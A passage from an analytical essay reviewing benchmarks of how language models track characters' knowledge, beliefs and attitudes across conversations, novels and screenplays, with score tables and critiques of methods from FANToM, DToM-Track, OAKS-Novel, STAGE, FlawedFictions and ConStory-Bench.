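The test is only partial evidence about speech, because the column for facts mixes what people said with what they did. *Hamlet* is also a risky choice because a model could answer correctly without any text when the original names were restored, and some answers anticipated later events even with the new names. Yet all three models scored lower on facts in *Hamlet* than in the new script, so memory of the play evidently didn't make the test easy. The researchers suggest the scores were lower because the play has a more complex plot and characters.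 The models are from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

A model also receives every earlier episode, including those its character missed. The ghost names the murderer to Hamlet alone, so at the end of the first act his friend Horatio should not be able to answer the question about the ghost. By the third act Hamlet has told him, and his answer should change. Asking Horatio the same question at both points would test whether the model tracks who has heard the ghost's words as well as what the ghost said.

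### Knowing who was there to hear it

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models track who heard what, using 256 conversations in which people leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model being tested reads the whole conversation and answers questions about who knows the breed. A language model wrote the conversations, and human workers checked them.

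Each fact comes with six types of question:

- what Kailey believes about the breed, answered freely
- the same question with two options
- a list of everyone who could answer "What breed is Linda's dog?"
- a list of everyone who knows that it is a golden retriever
- whether each person could answer the question, yes or no
- whether each person knows the fact, yes or no

The questions all depend on who heard Linda. If a model says that Kailey doesn't know the breed but then lists her among those who do, its first answer is poor evidence that it tracked her absence. The researchers therefore report how often a model answers every question about the same fact correctly. The main version of this score leaves out the free-form answers.

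People got 87.5 per cent of these sets right. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 26.6 per cent and the October version 14.8 per cent, even when told to think step by step. In the lists, models more often included someone who had missed the information than left out someone who had heard it. They also did worse when they received the whole conversation instead of just the part around the absence.

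The scoring is stricter for models than for people. Judging by the number of questions in the dataset, a set has about twelve answers on average, but people skipped the yes-or-no questions because their lists already contained the same information, which left them with about four. Small error rates add up, as they do in Kosinski's 16-sentence tasks. With 95 per cent accuracy on each answer, a model would get every answer right in about 54 per cent of sets and a person in about 81 per cent, though this can't explain GPT-4's low score.

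This kind of scoring may also help explain why newer models improve on such tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering were more robust to changes in a task or its wording. They attribute the gains to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

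Recent studies mostly score the questions separately, so their results aren't comparable with the 87.5 per cent for people. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 324 of the belief questions and asked models to reason step by step. GPT-5.4 got 88.0 per cent right, Gemini 3 Flash 83.0 and the smaller Gemma 4 68.8. In October 2026, Chung, Chan and colleagues reported lower scores in *Jev-ToM*, where models answered 1,805 two-option questions with just an option label. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 72.2 per cent, lower than a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which scored 77.6. The two studies used different sets of questions, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much reasoning helps.

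The most informative recent results come from Wang and Zang (2026), in *ABACUS*, who paired two facts from the same conversation, one that a person heard and one that the same person missed. A model that always answers that the person doesn't know gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs. These are the scores of Kimi K3, a large model that reasoned at its highest setting:

| Question | Single questions | Both in a pair |
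|---|---|---|
| What does the person believe? | 84.5% | 70% |
| Does the person have the information? | 73.0% | 50% |
| Could the person answer the question? | 73.5% | 52% |

There were 100 pairs of each kind. In the second row, Kimi K3 got 146 of 200 answers right. Of these, 100 came from the 50 pairs it completed, and the other 46 each came from a pair in which it got only one answer right. With yes-or-no answers, this happens only when a model gives the same answer twice, so in nearly half of the pairs Kimi K3 treated the person as having heard both facts or neither. Scores were higher on the belief questions, which is odd because what someone believes about a fact depends on whether they heard it. Some of the belief answers may have come from clues in the wording of the options.

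Testers can also check separately whether a model knows who heard what. For *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), people marked who perceived each utterance in FANToM conversations, so a tester can tell whether a model misjudged who was listening or drew the wrong conclusion from who was. Speakers in these conversations announce most arrivals and departures, with remarks such as "Hey, I'm back", so it is easier to track who is listening than in a novel with an eavesdropper. The labels in the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus wouldn't help with eavesdroppers, because they record only the people the speaker seems to think can hear.

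In Lei and colleagues' method, a model goes through the conversation and builds a record of what each person could observe and still believes, then answers from that record. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88.0 to 97.5 per cent and Gemma 4's from 68.8 to 86.1 per cent. Lei and colleagues found that the remaining errors often involved latecomers. Models treated someone who caught the end of a conversation as having heard all of it, or someone who heard a later remark as knowing the related earlier ones.

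## How beliefs and attitudes change over a story

At breakfast, Marta learned that Ines had promised Tomas not to tell her where the letter was. Suppose she then stops trusting Ines. A model writing the next chapters has to track her new attitude, but it also needs the old one, or it can't write a scene in which Marta wonders why she ever gave Ines a key. It also has to track when her attitude changed, because she should still trust Ines in a flashback to the previous week.

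Questions about a single point in the story can't fully test whether a model tracks how beliefs and attitudes change. A model would get every question about the present right if it always reported the latest state, and every question about the beginning right if it never updated.

### Recalling a belief that a character has given up

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) introduces DToM-Track, a set of 5,794 questions about short dialogues in which people change their minds. In one dialogue, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes that same-day booking is possible. Ben, the manager, knows that guests must book 24 hours ahead, and Alex learns this partway through the conversation. The questions ask what Alex believed before, what Alex believes now, and at which turn the belief changed. Each question has four options, so random guessing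 would score about 25 per cent.

Llama 3 70B wrote the dialogues by playing both characters, each of whom had private thoughts the other couldn't see. The researchers planned each change and told the model to signal it with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized". Some changes concern intentions, wishes or emotions instead of beliefs.

Six models scored between 35.7 and 63.3 per cent overall. Three of them appear below, with the average for all six:

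| What the question asks | Questions | Average of six | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the change happened | 591 | 67.5% | 76.1% | 75.0% | 47.2% |
| The state after the change | 527 | 63.9% | 71.3% | 68.5% | 57.9% |
| The state at a given turn | 1,807 | 50.1% | 65.5% | 57.7% | 35.6% |
| What one character thinks the other believes | 768 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 57.9% | 37.0% |
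| A false belief | 1,761 | 44.7% | 59.2% | 45.9% | 35.6% |
| The state before the change | 340 | 27.7% | 40.9% | 27.6% | 12.1% |

The models were far better at identifying the current state than the one it replaced. On the earlier state, they averaged little better than chance, but their scores differed. Llama 3.1 8B scored well below chance, which random guessing would hardly ever produce over 340 questions, so it was favoring wrong options. In the published example, one of the wrong options is the new belief.

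A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model gives the latest belief in a share p of the questions, whatever they ask, and guesses blindly in the rest. If the new belief is always among the options, its expected scores are

after the change: p + (1 − p)/4
before the change: (1 − p)/4.

With p = 0.44 these come to 58 and 14 per cent, close to the 57.9 and 12.1 per cent that Llama 3.1 8B scored. With p = 0.40 they come to 55 and 15 per cent, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 55.0 and 15.6. The results for these two models therefore look much like a habit of naming the latest belief. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't fit this pattern. Given its score after the change, the same habit would predict about 10 per cent before it, but the model scored 40.9, so it must have identified many of the earlier beliefs.

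Nguyen and colleagues compare the errors to two effects in human memory: recency bias, in which the latest information has too much influence, and interference, in which a new memory makes an old one harder to retrieve. The analogy is reasonable, but the whole dialogue is in the model's context when it answers, so it hasn't forgotten the earlier belief in the way a person might. The dialogues also make the new belief easier to find, because a phrase like "I just realized" marks it, whereas Alex may never say outright that same-day booking is possible. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these phrases may act as cues and plan to vary them. Another useful check would be to have the character state the old belief as plainly as the new one.

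They also argue that the problem comes from how models represent and retrieve earlier states, not from their size, because the gap persists in larger models. But it shrinks from 46 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 30 in Llama 3.3 70B, so size evidently matters. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, and there are no human scores for comparison. The dialogues are only about ten turns long, which makes the low scores more striking, but we can infer little from them about novels, where hundreds of pages may separate a belief from its correction.

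### Asking the same question throughout a novel

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can track details that change repeatedly over a whole novel. Its OAKS-Novel test divides 39 novels into pieces of about 2,000 tokens. After each piece, a model receives the story so far and answers the same multiple-choice questions again. One question about *Around the World in Eighty Days* asks how Phileas Fogg and his servant are travelling, and the answer changes from a steamer to a train to an elephant and back to a train.

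The test has 870 questions, and the right answer changes 4.7 times on average as the story progresses. Every question includes an option saying the story hasn't yet given the answer, which is correct until the information appears. One of the changes is therefore often the first mention of a fact, which is easier to track than a change to a known fact. Random guessing would score 18.6 per cent.

| Model | All questions | Two or three changes | Five or more changes |
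|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7% | 83.7% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.5% | 80.3% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.7% | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.2% | 70.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 62.5% | 47.6% |

Every model did worse when the answer changed more often. But an answer that changes about five times in 78 pieces stays the same at roughly 94 per cent of the steps, so the overall score mostly reflects how models do when nothing relevant has just happened. Kim and colleagues therefore also report what models did at each kind of step:

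| What should happen | What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | Switched to the right answer | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| | Had already given the new answer | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| | Switched to a wrong answer | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| | Kept an answer that was wrong | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| The answer stays the same | Kept the right answer | 72.6% | 60.3% |
| | Switched to the right answer late | 4.1% | 5.0% |
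| | Switched to a wrong answer | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| | Kept a wrong answer | 15.8% | 25.2% |

Adding up the correct rows shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 81.2 per cent of the time just after a change and 76.7 per cent of the time otherwise. For Qwen3 235B, the figures are 66.5 and 65.3 per cent. Surprisingly, both models did better just after a change. At that point, the deciding sentence is in the last 2,000 tokens the model has read. Later, it is further back, among other events that could suggest a different answer. This fits the recency explanation, but the test has no questions about past states, so it can't show whether models could still report them.

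Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the new answer too early about as often, 14.1 per cent of the time, on a companion test with invented facts, where memory can't help. Giving the new answer early therefore may not mean that a model remembers the book. An outdated or mistaken answer can also become right by chance, especially when an earlier state returns.

A correct answer doesn't always show that a model followed the text. In an analysis of answers that came with reasoning, 18.8 per cent had the right answer and the right evidence, while 14.2 per cent had the right answer but the wrong evidence. So more than two in five correct answers relied on an irrelevant passage or on the model's own knowledge. On the novels, turning on extended reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for Qwen3 30B and 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

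### Updating a character's state from scene to scene

*STAGE* (2026) tests whether models can write down everything that matters about a character, which is harder than choosing from a list. It uses 151 film screenplays, 109 in English and 42 in Chinese, averaging about 30,000 words. For 434 characters, it records goals, knowledge, relationships, identity and constraints at 2,925 checkpoints. It also records what caused each change, and whether the character witnessed an event, heard about it, inferred it or doesn't know of it.

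One example follows Barbara from *August: Osage County*, who is called Clara Ford in a version of the script with the names changed. By scene 16, Clara has confronted her mother, Vivian, then apologised and taken her hand. In scene 55, after a family fight, she has the house searched for her mother's pills and says she is in charge now. By scene 75, she has learned what Vivian kept from her, rejects the idea that the two of them are alike, and leaves. A summary of the final scene alone would miss that she had once tried to make peace.

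In the tracking task, the model doesn't read the script itself. An automatic extractor lists what happens to the character between two checkpoints, and the model combines this list with the character's previous state. It then writes up to eight statements about the current state and up to four about what has changed. A judge compares these with the reference statements, and

coverage = (fully covered + 0.5 × partly covered) / (all reference statements).

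Statements that are missing or contradicted get no points. A separate contradiction rate is the share of the model's own statements that conflict with the script.

The researchers ran the task in two ways. In one, the model always starts from the correct previous state. In the other, it starts from the state it wrote at the last checkpoint, so mistakes can carry over. Each cell below gives the results in that order.

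| Model | Coverage of current state | Coverage of changes | Contradictions among stated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5%, 72.1% | 78.8%, 76.5% | 4.1%, 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.2%, 65.4% | 73.5%, 71.0% | 4.8%, 5.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 66.5%, 63.4% | 72.1%, 70.4% | 6.6%, 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1%, 55.3% | 62.8%, 57.6% | 7.9%, 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6%, 47.1% | 52.3%, 44.8% | 11.2%, 13.5% |
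| Qwen3 8B | 48.2%, 36.5% | 42.5%, 31.0% | 15.1%, 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1%, 29.4% | 36.8%, 23.2% | 18.5%, 23.8% |

All of the models covered less when they worked from their own notes. The loss was small for GPT-5.5 and large for the models with eight billion parameters. The researchers call the main problem "silent forgetting", because coverage fell much more than contradictions rose. This fits the set-up, in which the notes are the model's only record of earlier scenes. If a model leaves Clara's attempt at peace out of its notes once, it can't recover that event unless a later scene mentions it. For the smallest models, contradictions also rose by four or five points, so forgetting was not their only problem.

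The loss may not be real for the strong models. It averaged 3.3 points for the current state and 2.9 for changes across the top four rows of the table, and both 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero. More importantly, even GPT-5.5 missed about a quarter of the current state and a fifth of the changes when it started from a correct state, so errors carried over from earlier checkpoints can't explain those misses.

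Coverage of changes measures tracking better than coverage of the current state does. A model that starts from the correct previous state can cover much of the current state by copying whatever still holds, just as a model in the earlier tests with boxes and beakers could score well by repeating their initial contents, but copying doesn't help it cover changes. Low coverage doesn't always mean that a model missed something, though, because it may have given priority to a different development than the one in the reference list.

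### Explaining a change when the evidence is available

A second task in *STAGE* has 5,010 questions whose answers draw on several scenes. One asks how Clara goes from trying to steady the family to taking over the house and finally breaking with Vivian. Models answer in their own words, and the judge marks each answer right or wrong. (This particular question already gives the stages in order, so a model has to supply only the events behind them.)

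When given script passages retrieved by a search system, GPT-5.5 averaged 62.5 per cent, and three other strong models scored between 60.8 and 61.6. For about 3,000 questions, the search found every scene the annotators considered necessary, but 27 to 30 per cent of the answers were still wrong. With all the scenes available, models correctly answered only 45 to 49 per cent of questions about the order or timing of events.

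Missing evidence therefore explains only some of the errors. Accuracy was about 24 to 27 points lower when the search missed a scene, but some of that gap may be because scenes are easier to find for simple questions. Access to the full text doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Kimi 2.6 averaged 50.6 per cent when given whole screenplays, though no other model was tested that way.

Questions about relationships were among the easiest. With the same search system, Qwen3 235B answered 78 per cent of them correctly at least once in five attempts, compared with 45 per cent of questions about time. This is encouraging for tracking attitudes, but there were only 296 relationship questions, and some concern lasting roles, such as who employs whom, which a model can get right without noticing any change.

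Since many of the films are famous, the researchers also made a version of each screenplay with the title removed and the characters and other identifying details renamed. Renaming changed average accuracy on the questions by −1.3 to +0.6 points, which could easily be chance. When models received only the questions and no script, they answered 11 to 20 per cent correctly with the original names and 10 to 17 per cent with the new ones. The original names evidently helped models little, though a model may still recognise a film by its plot.

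On the tracking task with new names, the four strong models lost 9.5 points of state coverage and 9.7 points of change coverage when they worked from their own notes. This was about three times the loss with the original names, possibly because models that recognise the film can fill in what their notes leave out. That explanation remains a guess, since the confidence intervals again include zero, though only just.

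All of these scores come from one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a sample of 1,000 outputs, it matched the human raters' agreed verdict in 90.3 per cent of cases, close to the 91.7 per cent agreement between two people working separately. However, the same model also drafted the benchmark's reference material. People checked all 5,010 questions but only a sample of the character states, where they could verify 94.5 per cent of 1,200 statements after corrections. If DeepSeek's drafts omit some kind of development, other models won't lose marks for missing it, and the agreement figure won't reveal the gap.

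### Speaking as the character is now

In *PHASE-Tree*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use Chandler Bing from the television series *Friends* to illustrate what they call "stale-state failure". Chandler starts out joking about his fear of commitment and later becomes a devoted husband. A model that has him mock marriage in a late episode may get his voice right, but it has missed how he has changed.

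*STAGE* includes a role-play task in which a model speaks as a character at a given checkpoint, and the judge scores the reply from 1 to 5 on four qualities. With only a description of the character, GPT-5.5 scored 4.91 for natural dialogue and 4.76 for being in character, but 1.82 for faithfulness to the character's memories, which the description doesn't contain. When it also received everything the character could remember at that point, faithfulness rose to 4.96. The dialogue sounded almost as good without the memories, so a reader couldn't rely on fluent dialogue as a sign that the model knew what had happened.

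Supplying only the five most relevant memories made the characters slightly more convincing but less accurate. When GPT-5.5 had all the memories instead of five, its score for being in character fell from 4.97 to 4.88, while its faithfulness score rose from 4.44 to 4.96. Conversations with several turns were harder, with faithfulness scores of 3.72 for GPT-5.5 and 4.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 even with all the memories. In one failure, someone asks Ivy, Clara's sister in the original film, whether it is wise to leave for New York with Charles. GPT-5.5 replied with an old line of hers about whether another character is "clean", which sounded natural but ignored both the question and her decision to go.

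Tang and colleagues built LongEvoRoleBench to test for outdated character states in longer stories. The benchmark takes dialogue from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*, plus four sets of shorter conversations, and has a model write a character's next line. GPT-4.1 gives the line two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how well it fits the character's current profile and one for how well it fits the conversation. A third score measures how close the line is in meaning to the real one. Half of each average comes from early seasons and half from later ones, when characters may have changed.

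They also propose a way to keep the profile up to date. Name and backstory never change, mood can change from moment to moment, and everything else changes at a speed that depends on the trait. A language model suggests updates after each episode, and for most traits a fixed rule accepts a suggestion only if

episodes with evidence ≥ a, important events ≥ b, and episodes since the last update ≥ c.

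For personality and speaking style, a is 16 and b is 6, so a change needs evidence from most of a season. A relationship can change after one important event. The researchers based these thresholds on their sense of how stories usually work rather than fitting them to data.

The results below are averages for the four long stories, all with the same seven-billion-parameter model:

| What the model receives about the character | Fits the profile | Fits the conversation | Similarity to the real line |
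|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.33 | 3.32 | 0.268 |
| A profile rewritten by a language model | 2.99 | 3.47 | 0.275 |
| A structured profile that never changes | 2.90 | 3.33 | 0.271 |
| The same profile, updated after episodes | 2.89 | 3.36 | 0.271 |
| The updated profile, plus changes within the scene | 3.00 | 3.70 | 0.314 |

The full system did best, but updating the profile between episodes made almost no difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from notes on what the character had just learned and felt in the current scene. This is a problem for a test of long-term change, and it probably happened because most lines don't depend on such change. For example, Chandler can ask for coffee the same way before and after his wedding. A better test would select the lines that only the later Chandler would say, and compare each model's output with the old and the new profile.

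Another reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 both extracted the character states and judged the lines. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of 200 responses. The tested model also receives the character's state in its prompt, so, like the role-play in *STAGE*, the test measures whether a model uses an up-to-date state, not whether it could have worked that state out from the story.

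### Feelings and intentions in classic novels

*EvolvTrip* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow characters' minds as a plot develops. Its test set, LitCharToM, has 2,539 four-option questions about the beliefs, wishes, emotions and intentions of characters in 20 classic books. GPT-4o wrote the questions from plot summaries and dialogue that included the characters' private thoughts, and people then checked them.

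Yang and colleagues first had models answer from the current part of the plot, in prompts of about 2,500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.7 per cent and Qwen3 8B 57.4. The researchers then added summaries of the earlier plot, which should help if the answers depend on a character's history. Most models with up to 14 billion parameters lost between three and seven points, while the larger ones held steady or improved. DeepSeek-R1 went from 70.7 to 71.0 per cent, and Qwen3 32B from 60.2 to 64.4. These figures, from the paper's own tables, contradict the researchers' statement that all models did worse with the summaries.

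So the history added very little for the best models. Either they used it poorly, or most of the questions could be answered from the current scene. If the second explanation is right, LitCharToM tests whether a model can infer a character's mental state at one moment, despite its aim. Its prompts are also far shorter than the books the characters come from.

The researchers' main proposal is to give models notes on each character's mental states, marked with the point in the plot where they apply. A note might record that Elizabeth feels resentment towards Darcy. With these notes, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 70.7 to 74.4 per cent and Qwen3 8B from 57.4 to 62.1, though two models with about 70 billion parameters didn't improve at all on the current plot alone. GPT-4o wrote both the notes and the questions from the same material, so a note may sometimes contain the answer. The gains show that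 models can use such notes, but they are weak evidence that a record of past states caused the improvement.

### Deciding what a character feels

In a test of changing attitudes, someone has to decide what the attitude is at each point in the story. For OAKS-Novel, Kim and colleagues hired 18 freelancers who had already read the books. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, and the freelancers marked the right answer after every piece of text. Whenever the answer changed, they had to copy out the sentence that justified the change.

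One question asks for Elizabeth Bennet's opinion of Mr Darcy. In an example of how the labels work, she first considers him proud and disagreeable, then considers him a dishonest man who breaks his word, and then resents his view of her. Later she is ashamed of her own prejudice and respects him. "She loves him" is also on the list. Several of these answers can be true at once, since Elizabeth can think Darcy both proud and dishonest. To get a single right answer, the researchers reworded questions to ask for the latest opinion or discovery. For instance, "How does Mr. Darcy's assessment of Elizabeth Bennet's appearance evolve?" became a question about his latest assessment.

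This makes scoring simple, but it splits mixed feelings into a series of separate ones. It also favours attitudes that the text makes explicit. Under the instructions, a character counts as having understood something if she nods in agreement, but not if she only listens to the explanation. Only 55 per cent of the drafted questions passed the checks, and the instructions excluded subjective or ambiguous ones. Ines's failure to say good night would probably not qualify, because no sentence states that her feelings towards Tomas have changed.

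*STAGE* and PHASE-Tree would treat the same evening differently. Under the instructions in *STAGE*, only lasting emotional attitudes count, so Ines's coolness might not count until it had continued for several scenes. PHASE-Tree would immediately record a shift in attitude as part of the current scene, but would change the relationship itself only if the broken trust seemed important enough. A model's statement that the friendship had cooled could therefore be correct under one scheme and premature under the other.

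The agreement figures don't show how often readers disagree about such cases. Two people who separately checked character states in *STAGE* agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But they were checking written statements against the scenes cited for them, which is much easier than reading a script and deciding independently what a character feels. When they scored role-play, their κ was also 0.85 for whether a reply stayed within the character's knowledge, but it was lower for whether the reply was in character (0.81) and whether it sounded natural (0.71).

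Reviewers in *STAGE* had to remove motives that nothing in the script supported, passing moods that the drafting model had recorded as lasting changes, and characters' claims that it had recorded as facts. If Ines says she is tired, an annotator could make any of these mistakes by inventing a reason for her anger, deciding that the friendship is over, or taking her at her word.

For attitudes like hers, a tester could ask several readers to rate how warmly Ines feels towards Tomas after each scene, from 1 to 5, and keep every rating. The story is probably ambiguous where the ratings differ widely. The tester could then check whether a model's ratings fall when the readers' do, and whether they recover in the version where Ines opens the door and laughs with Tomas over the tea.

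## Noticing and avoiding contradictions

A sentence that contradicts an earlier part of a story should surprise a reader who has kept track of the story. In a story from a 1993 study by Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien, Mary is a strict vegetarian who later orders a cheeseburger and fries. In a second version, she doesn't care what she eats. People read the sentence about her order more slowly when she is a vegetarian, even though its wording is the same in both versions. The order fits the sentences just before it, so a reader who remembered only those would have no reason to slow down.

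In March 2026, de Langis and colleagues applied this method to six language models, using 25 pairs of stories. Eighteen pairs came from a 2024 reading study, which had taken most of them from Albrecht and O'Brien, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude. They compared the perplexity of the critical sentence in the two versions of each story, much as psychologists compare reading times. They also trained a probe to recognise the contradictory version from the model's internal state at the end of that sentence, and had each model rate the coherence of the whole story from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the request.

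| Model | Perplexity tells the versions apart | Probe tells them apart | Rating, coherent | Rating, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% | 94.2% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 77.2% | 84.2% | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% | 95.8% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 85.0% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 84.5% | 85.0% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
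| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9% | 80.0% | 6.63 | 6.61 |

For every model, the critical sentence was less expected on average in the contradictory version, and the probe was right at least 80 per cent of the time. Yet only two models lowered their ratings by more than a point. Llama 3.1 70B lowered its ratings by almost two points on average for a contradiction, while Qwen2.5 7B lowered its ratings by 0.02. Qwen's answers were more informative than that average suggests, because by another of the paper's measures they distinguished the two versions 72 per cent of the time. Asking the models a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent did not improve the results.

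The comparison favours perplexity and the probe, because the researchers knew which sentence to look at. A model rating the whole story had to find that sentence and then weigh one odd meal against an otherwise sensible story. A rating of 6 may simply be lenient. But some models found faults that weren't there. Qwen3 8B, for example, flagged it as odd that a man who goes for walks also does other workouts.

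Ten of the contradictions involve a setting, such as rain on a desert holiday, and 15 involve a character's trait, such as Mary's diet. Perplexity rose more for the setting contradictions, and the probe generally did better on them. De Langis and colleagues suggest that general knowledge explains the difference, since models may already know that deserts are dry but can learn what Mary eats only from the story. If they are right, some of the models' apparent sensitivity to contradictions comes from general knowledge rather than from tracking the story.

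That is plausible, but traits also rule out less than climates do. A vegetarian can give in to temptation, so a model may be right to rate the cheeseburger as only slightly unlikely. The researchers note that people took about the same time over both kinds of sentence, 1.97 seconds for settings and 1.91 for traits. It would be more relevant to compare how much the contradiction slowed people down in each kind, but there was too little data to test that.

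A third version of the stories helps show whether the probe detects contradiction or merely surprise. In it, Mary's friend Joan has overheard people discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary, so the cheeseburger no longer contradicts anything. Probes correctly distinguished this version from the contradictory one only 41 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The probes may therefore have responded mainly to how unexpected the order was, or even to the mention of a vegetarian. In human readers, too, such explanations only partly remove the effect. The experiment is small, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 may well do better.

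### Plot holes planted in fairy tales

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested whether models can find a plot hole with no hint about where it is or whether there is one. Their test, FlawedFictions, uses old short stories averaging 731 words, including fairy tales, myths and legends.

To plant a plot hole, the researchers had GPT-4o divide a story into three acts and list facts established in the first. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the story as though one of those facts were false, and the researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In Marta's story, the fact might be that Ines watched Tomas hide the letter. In the rewrite she saw nothing, so the next day she helps Marta search the kitchen. After the original first act, her helping looks like a mistake, but she could be pretending, since she promised to keep quiet. Because an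 edit might not create a real contradiction, people checked the edited stories, and the researchers kept 207 of about 300. They added 207 unedited stories to make up the other half of the test.

The basic score measures whether a model correctly detects if a story has a plot hole. The stricter score also requires the model to correctly mark at least one sentence that contains the error and at least one that the error contradicts. If the story is sound, reporting no error is enough, so a model that never reports an error scores 50 per cent on both. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words. The table gives the basic score first and the stricter score second.

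| Model | Short stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76%, 67% | 56%, 35% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70%, 65% | 61%, 53% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64%, 58% | 56%, 42% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 63%, 47% | 45%, 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57%, 38% | 53%, 16% |
| Never reports an error | 50%, 50% | 51%, 51% |
| People | 76%, 68% | not tested |

The two scores differ only on flawed stories in which a model correctly reported an error but marked the wrong sentences. On the short stories, such cases account for 16 of o3-mini's 63 points, or about a quarter of its correct verdicts. When o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, it went from fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens to more than 5,000, but its stricter score fell from 52 to 47 per cent.

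The human scores come from nine English students, who read 50 of the short stories. The students mostly erred by overlooking details, while models more often reported errors that weren't there. Models took a character's bluff for a contradiction, lost track of who was still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale.

A model could score higher by comparing the changed detail with a memorised version of the original tale, or by detecting GPT-4 Turbo's style in the edited half. The low scores in 2025 suggest that neither shortcut helped much, but a high score from a newer model would need checking for both.

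Few newer scores exist. In December 2025, Gurung and colleagues used the short stories as a training task. They cited o3-mini's score of 63 per cent as an example of what large closed models could do, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 76 per cent. The closest evidence from 2026 is the narrower test of characters who know things they could not know, in which the best model scored somewhat lower than people did.

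### Errors in stories that models write

Consistent writing is weak evidence that a model tracks narrative state, because the model chooses which facts to establish and can avoid contradicting them by never mentioning them again. If Marta goes to bed without looking for her letter, the chapter is consistent even if the model has lost track of where the letter is. When a model reads a flawed story instead, the text is fixed and the tester knows the right answer. But writing is harder in one respect, because the model must keep later chapters consistent with every detail it invents. A model that can spot an error in someone else's story may therefore still make the same error in its own.

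Another model usually has to find the errors. Ahuja and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for them in models' retellings of fairy tales, with a second check of each reported error. It reported errors in 14 per cent of the originals and in 27 to 53 per cent of the modern adaptations, depending on which model wrote them. For summaries, the lowest rate for any model was 45 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the stories they summarised. In one summary, a dragon in a year-long sleep suddenly chases a prince, because the model left out the scene in which the dragon's brothers wake him. Many of the reports may be false alarms, since this detector gave the wrong verdict on about a quarter of the short stories in the main test.

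Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, looked for errors in longer stories. Their test, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The model o4-mini searches each story for 19 kinds of error in five groups: timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and narration and style. Examples include a journey with two different durations, a character who forgets an old friend, and eyes that change colour. The checker compares suspicious passages and quotes the ones that conflict. The main score is

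errors per 10,000 words = errors / (words / 10,000),

averaged over all of a model's stories. According to Wan and Chen, the released code counts each kind of error at most once per story, so three changes of eye colour count as one error.

| Model | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
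| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. GPT-4o's stories fell far short of the requested length, so they contained fewer facts to contradict.

The true error rates are probably higher. When Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found 55 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found about 14 per cent on average. The researchers conclude that the checker is more reliable than human experts, but the novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so careful readers would surely find more.

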